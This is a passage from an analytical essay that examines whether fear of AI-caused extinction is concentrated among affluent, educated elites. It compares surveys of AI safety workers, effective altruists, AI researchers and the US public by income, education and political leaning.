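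Attendees were also selected within the field. One critic complained that the invitations favoured people who already shared the outlook of a few connected institutions, and guessed that this outlook represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that attendees leaned that way but thought this was fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter listed several schools of thought outside the main cluster, including Pause AI campaigners and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who tend to be more pessimistic, and academic machine-learning researchers, who tend to be less so. It therefore isn't obvious which way the selection moved the result. An attendee replied that about half of these schools were decently represented.

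The leaders' concerns also extended beyond a single doomsday scenario. Of the 59, 43 said the field should put more effort into the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over, mainly because of respondents who expected human-level AI to arrive later. They may still have believed in that danger but thought other risks were more neglected.

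For an earlier survey in 2021, a researcher sent two questions about existential risk to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The researcher warned that people's views might have affected whether they answered. Little is known about the 62% who didn't reply, and even a modest link between worry and willingness to respond could shift the average noticeably.

Much less is known about safety workers' class than about their beliefs, and the published summary of the 2026 survey has no figures for gender, education or income. AE Studio, a technology company that works on alignment, ran two surveys in 2024, one of alignment researchers and one of effective altruists. About 375 people took part, answering questions about demographics and personality as well as opinions. Surveying the two groups separately made sense because many safety researchers aren't effective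 altruists.

LessWrong's 2024 survey can't show whether the alignment community is more or less male than the rest of the site, because only 62 respondents said outright that they belonged to it. If women were as rare among them as in the whole sample, there would be only about five. Programmes that train new safety researchers could provide better evidence, since they know who applied as well as whom they accepted. If they also asked applicants about their parents' education, they could show whether applicants already come from a narrow social class or the field narrows as people advance.

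## Does fear of AI doom rise with income and education among the general public?

Surveys of effective altruists, rationalist readers and safety workers leave out nearly everyone else, so they can't show whether fear of AI doom belongs to a social class. Defenders reply that the fear is widespread. Two studies make similar claims, though neither set out to answer the luxury-belief charge. Rethink Priorities' report on its Pulse survey of about 5,600 US adults concludes that the public worries about threats to humanity and about ethical problems such as biased algorithms. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the research site Clearer Thinking, says that concern about AI "cuts across demographics". If both are right, people outside the upper class hold the belief too.

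Polls give good evidence that many people are afraid. The evidence on whether richer and better-educated people are more afraid is much thinner.

### How many people are worried

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The poll found that 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. It followed a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have increased concern.

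The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the 73% who are worried number nearly 200 million. The 2024 EA Survey and the 2025 ACX survey had about 8,000 respondents between them. Even if all of them were worried Americans, they would be about four in every 100,000 worried adults. If the communities were a hundred times larger than their surveys, they would still be less than half a percent of worried adults. Their gender, degrees and salaries are therefore almost no guide to who in the country is worried.

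Quinnipiac's total also implies that at least about half of the worried have no bachelor's degree. About 36% of adults in the 2024 General Social Survey were graduates, so even if every graduate in the country were among the 73%, the other 37 points would have to come from people without degrees. This minimum would be much lower if fewer people were worried. If the total were 41%, as in another poll discussed below, non-graduates could make up as little as about an eighth of the worried.

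Worry about AI now divides more clearly along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Travis M. found no link between political leaning and overall concern about AI in data from October 2025, and was glad that the issue had not been politicised "yet".

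The rise among liberals gives some support to the Spectator Australia columnist's view that they have moved on from climate to AI. But in August 2025, 56% of Democrats named climate change among the most likely causes of human extinction, while 12% named AI. Liberals are also a political group rather than a class, and 44% of conservatives share the fear, so it is hardly confined to high-status progressives.

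### Income and education

The figures on Democrats come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also reports results by income. YouGov asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Overall, 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence". The share was 15% among people with family incomes under $50,000, 16% among those between $50,000 and $100,000, and 21% among those above $100,000.

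That is a slight rise with income, but it could easily be chance. The top band contained 242 people and the bottom band 450, so the margin of error on the 6-point gap between them is about 8 points after allowing for YouGov's weighting. Poorer respondents were also more likely to answer "don't know" (14% against 6%), and the gap shrinks to about 5 points among people who gave an answer. Answers varied more by region than by income, with 25% of people in the Northeast choosing AI, compared with 11% in the West, where Silicon Valley is.

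Even if the income gap is real, most people in the top income band did not choose AI, and most of those who did choose it were in lower bands. Applying the percentages to the number of people interviewed in each band gives about 68, 47 and 51 people who chose AI, so nearly seven in ten of them had family incomes under $100,000.

These bands are too broad to isolate a small elite, since a married couple of schoolteachers can earn more than $100,000. If Henderson's strict definition of upper class fits one American in a hundred, a poll this size would include about 11 such people. The poll could detect a strong tendency for fear to rise with income across the population, but not an unusual level of fear among graduates of a few universities.

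YouGov's 2025 tables don't break down the answers by education, so the evidence on education is more indirect. Travis M. recruited 403 people online and asked them to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 to 4. In a regression with 12 traits, household income, social class and education did not predict a person's average concern. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted it slightly, and all 12 traits together explained 8% of the variation.

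There are two problems with using this result here. Average concern covers everything from deepfakes to AI romances, so most of it is not about extinction. The regression also includes income, class and education together, so each estimate holds the other two constant. If all three reflect the same underlying advantage, the regression could split its effect among them so that none stands out.

The study's item on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything, partly avoids both problems. The short definition mentions only an AI that could shape civilisation "in ways harmful to humanity", so the item isn't purely about extinction, but half of the participants also read a longer description that ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. Travis M. checked this item against each trait separately and reported any significant correlation stronger than 0.15, which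 only spirituality had. A trait with a correlation of 0.15 would account for about 2% of the variation in concern, so any link with income or education was weak in this sample. However, the sample was not representative, and about three-quarters of participants claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI.

Larger surveys of general worry about AI found opposite relationships with income. In Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey from early 2025, people with lower incomes worried more, as did women and Democrats. But in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), 55% of people earning over $150,000 agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, compared with 45% of those earning under $50,000.

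The Verasight gap looks less like a difference in fear when each answer is counted separately. The share who strongly agreed was about the same in the lowest income group (16%) and the highest (15%), as was the share who disagreed (21% and 22%), but the share who chose "neutral" fell from 35% to 24%. As in the YouGov poll, people with more money were more willing to give an opinion, which can be mistaken for greater anxiety if only the percentage who agree is reported.

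People who have worked in technology are richer and better educated than average, and closer to where fear of AI doom supposedly originates. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), about 22% of people with family incomes over $100,000 had worked in the industry, compared with 13% of those under $50,000. Among people with tech experience, 43% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. They were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were unsure. The question didn't name AI, and the tech group could include receptionists as well as engineers, but the results show no sign that tech workers are especially fearful.

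### Where the class divide is

Income makes a much larger difference when pollsters ask whether AI will be good for people's own lives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60% of people with household incomes over $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, while 59% of those with incomes under $50,000 expected more harm than good. More graduates (48%) than non-graduates (32%) also expected more good than harm. Fox News (2026) found that women without a college degree were among the voters most hostile to AI, with 60% viewing it unfavourably.

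Higher earners are also more optimistic about AI's effect on their work. Semafor reported in August 2026 on a poll of American workers by Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal campaign group. Four in ten of those earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000.

By most measures, more people worry about jobs than about AI doom. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A smaller share, 36% of employed people in YouGov's *AI* (2026), were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay.

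The class divide is mainly over who expects to gain from AI, and affluent people are the more optimistic group, the opposite of what the luxury-belief charge implies. This matters for the argument that a slowdown would hurt the poor by depriving them of AI's benefits, because most poorer Americans don't expect to receive those benefits. They may be wrong, as people have been about other technologies, but a rich campaigner who wants to slow AI down isn't obviously imposing a preference they don't share.

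### How the wording changes the total

No single figure measures how many people fear extinction. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a much lower total than Quinnipiac's, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters. The table compares its results with Quinnipiac's and YouGov's.

| What respondents said | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% of adults |
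| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | February–March 2026 | 41% of adults |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% of voters |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | August 2025 | 16% of adults |
| AI is one of their top two political issues | May–June 2026 | 6% of voters |

Some of the variation comes from the surveys' dates, but much of it comes from differences in the questions. A person can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely, so calling extinction likely takes more conviction. When respondents could pick only three causes, AI had to compete with nuclear war, which 55% chose, and a person who ranks AI fourth may still be frightened of it.

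The option to be unsure explains only a small part of the gap between the two polls. On YouGov's question about technology, 14% of respondents were not sure, while about 2% gave Quinnipiac no opinion. Excluding the unsure raises YouGov's total from 41% to about 48%, still far below Quinnipiac's 73%.

Earlier questions can also influence the answers. YouGov ran two polls in 2023 on AI ending humanity. One first asked when humanity might end for any reason, then listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction. The other first asked about AI becoming more intelligent than people and about a pause in research. Having just thought about superhuman machines may make extinction by AI easier to imagine.

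Quinnipiac's question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Still, some of the 73% are probably thinking of terrorists using a chatbot rather than an AI that escapes human control. Critics usually mock the second scenario, though either could lead to extinction.

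None of this makes the fear an elite belief, since even the 27% in The Argument's poll would be tens of millions of voters. But it does mean defenders shouldn't quote 73% as the share of Americans who agree with effective altruists about AI.

### Is the worry shallow?

The Argument's results also suggest that most people who expect extinction don't treat it as urgent. In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25% thought so without naming AI as one of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. Since 6% of voters named AI, roughly two-thirds of that 6% must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

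Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change fast. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls gave little indication of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans. Another possible explanation is that some voters had the distant future in mind, since the published summary gives no deadline for extinction. Others may see nothing that a politician could do about it. A top-two question also leaves out most things that frighten people.

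Even so, there is fairly strong evidence that the public's worry is shallow. In the Pulse survey, 56% of adults said they worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all. In spring 2026, YouGov asked people to choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

Effective altruists differ most from the public in the priority they give AI risk. In the 2024 EA Survey, 35% rated AI risks a "top priority", a rating they could also give to other causes. The comparison with 6% of voters is loose, but the gap is large. Levels of concern look much closer. About 43% of ACX readers were on the worried side of the scale about existential risk from AI, and 41% of Americans were concerned about technology ending the human race. These communities seem unusual in how much they think the world should do about the danger.

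AI researchers rarely put extinction first either. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

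The 3.4% is a narrow count because separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The combined share is at most about 10%, since an answer could belong to more than one category. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey.

Asking researchers for their single greatest worry doesn't measure how many of them think extinction is a real possibility. In Travis M.'s study of the public, for example, superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 problems, but participants were on average more than "somewhat concerned" about it. When O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the British public, using a 2023 government survey, both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the leading harms. People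 in both groups tend to put familiar dangers first, but they may also fear an unfamiliar one.

About 81% of the researchers were men and 93% had a graduate degree, both higher shares than among respondents to the EA Survey. Yet only 3% put AI doom first, so being a highly educated man in a technical field is not enough to make someone do so. Their beliefs about the technology mattered more. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The researchers were also more optimistic than the public. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of people in the British survey.

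### Who sets the agenda

Critics can accept all these polls and still argue that what matters is who sets the agenda and pays for the work, since nearly 200 million worried Americans don't decide which researchers get grants or which experts advise a minister. O'Donovan and colleagues write that "a few powerful voices" dominate public debate about AI and direct attention to extreme promises and threats. Money is also concentrated. An estimated 60% of effective altruist giving once passed through a single funder.

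Polls can't rebut this claim, because it is about power rather than who holds a belief, but they can show whether influential people want what the public wants. Campaigners for an AI slowdown are close to majority opinion. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

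The field may be further from the public on which dangers matter most. About half of Americans worry more about people misusing AI, while a third worry more about AI acting on its own. A research programme devoted mainly to the second danger would therefore address the greater concern of only a third of Americans. Most of the leaders at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, which would bring the field closer to the public's priorities.

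The complaint about a narrow elite applies at least as well to the companies building AI. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, argues that a small, homogeneous group in San Francisco is designing a future most people don't want. Teslo cites a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 Americans, in which 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. In the same poll, 65% rejected a world without work, which many in the industry regard as a benefit. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, only 5% of adults thought the people leading AI development represented their interests.

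The public may have learned its fear from the elite, which would be more awkward for defenders. If a few people dominate the debate, widespread worry might reflect their influence rather than independent agreement. Travis M. ran a small experiment on whether reading more about a problem raises concern. Half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the other half also read a longer description with vivid examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on the five-point scale, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. But reading a few paragraphs in an online study is much weaker exposure than three years of headlines, and the rise in concern among liberals since 2023 shows that opinion can change a lot in that time.
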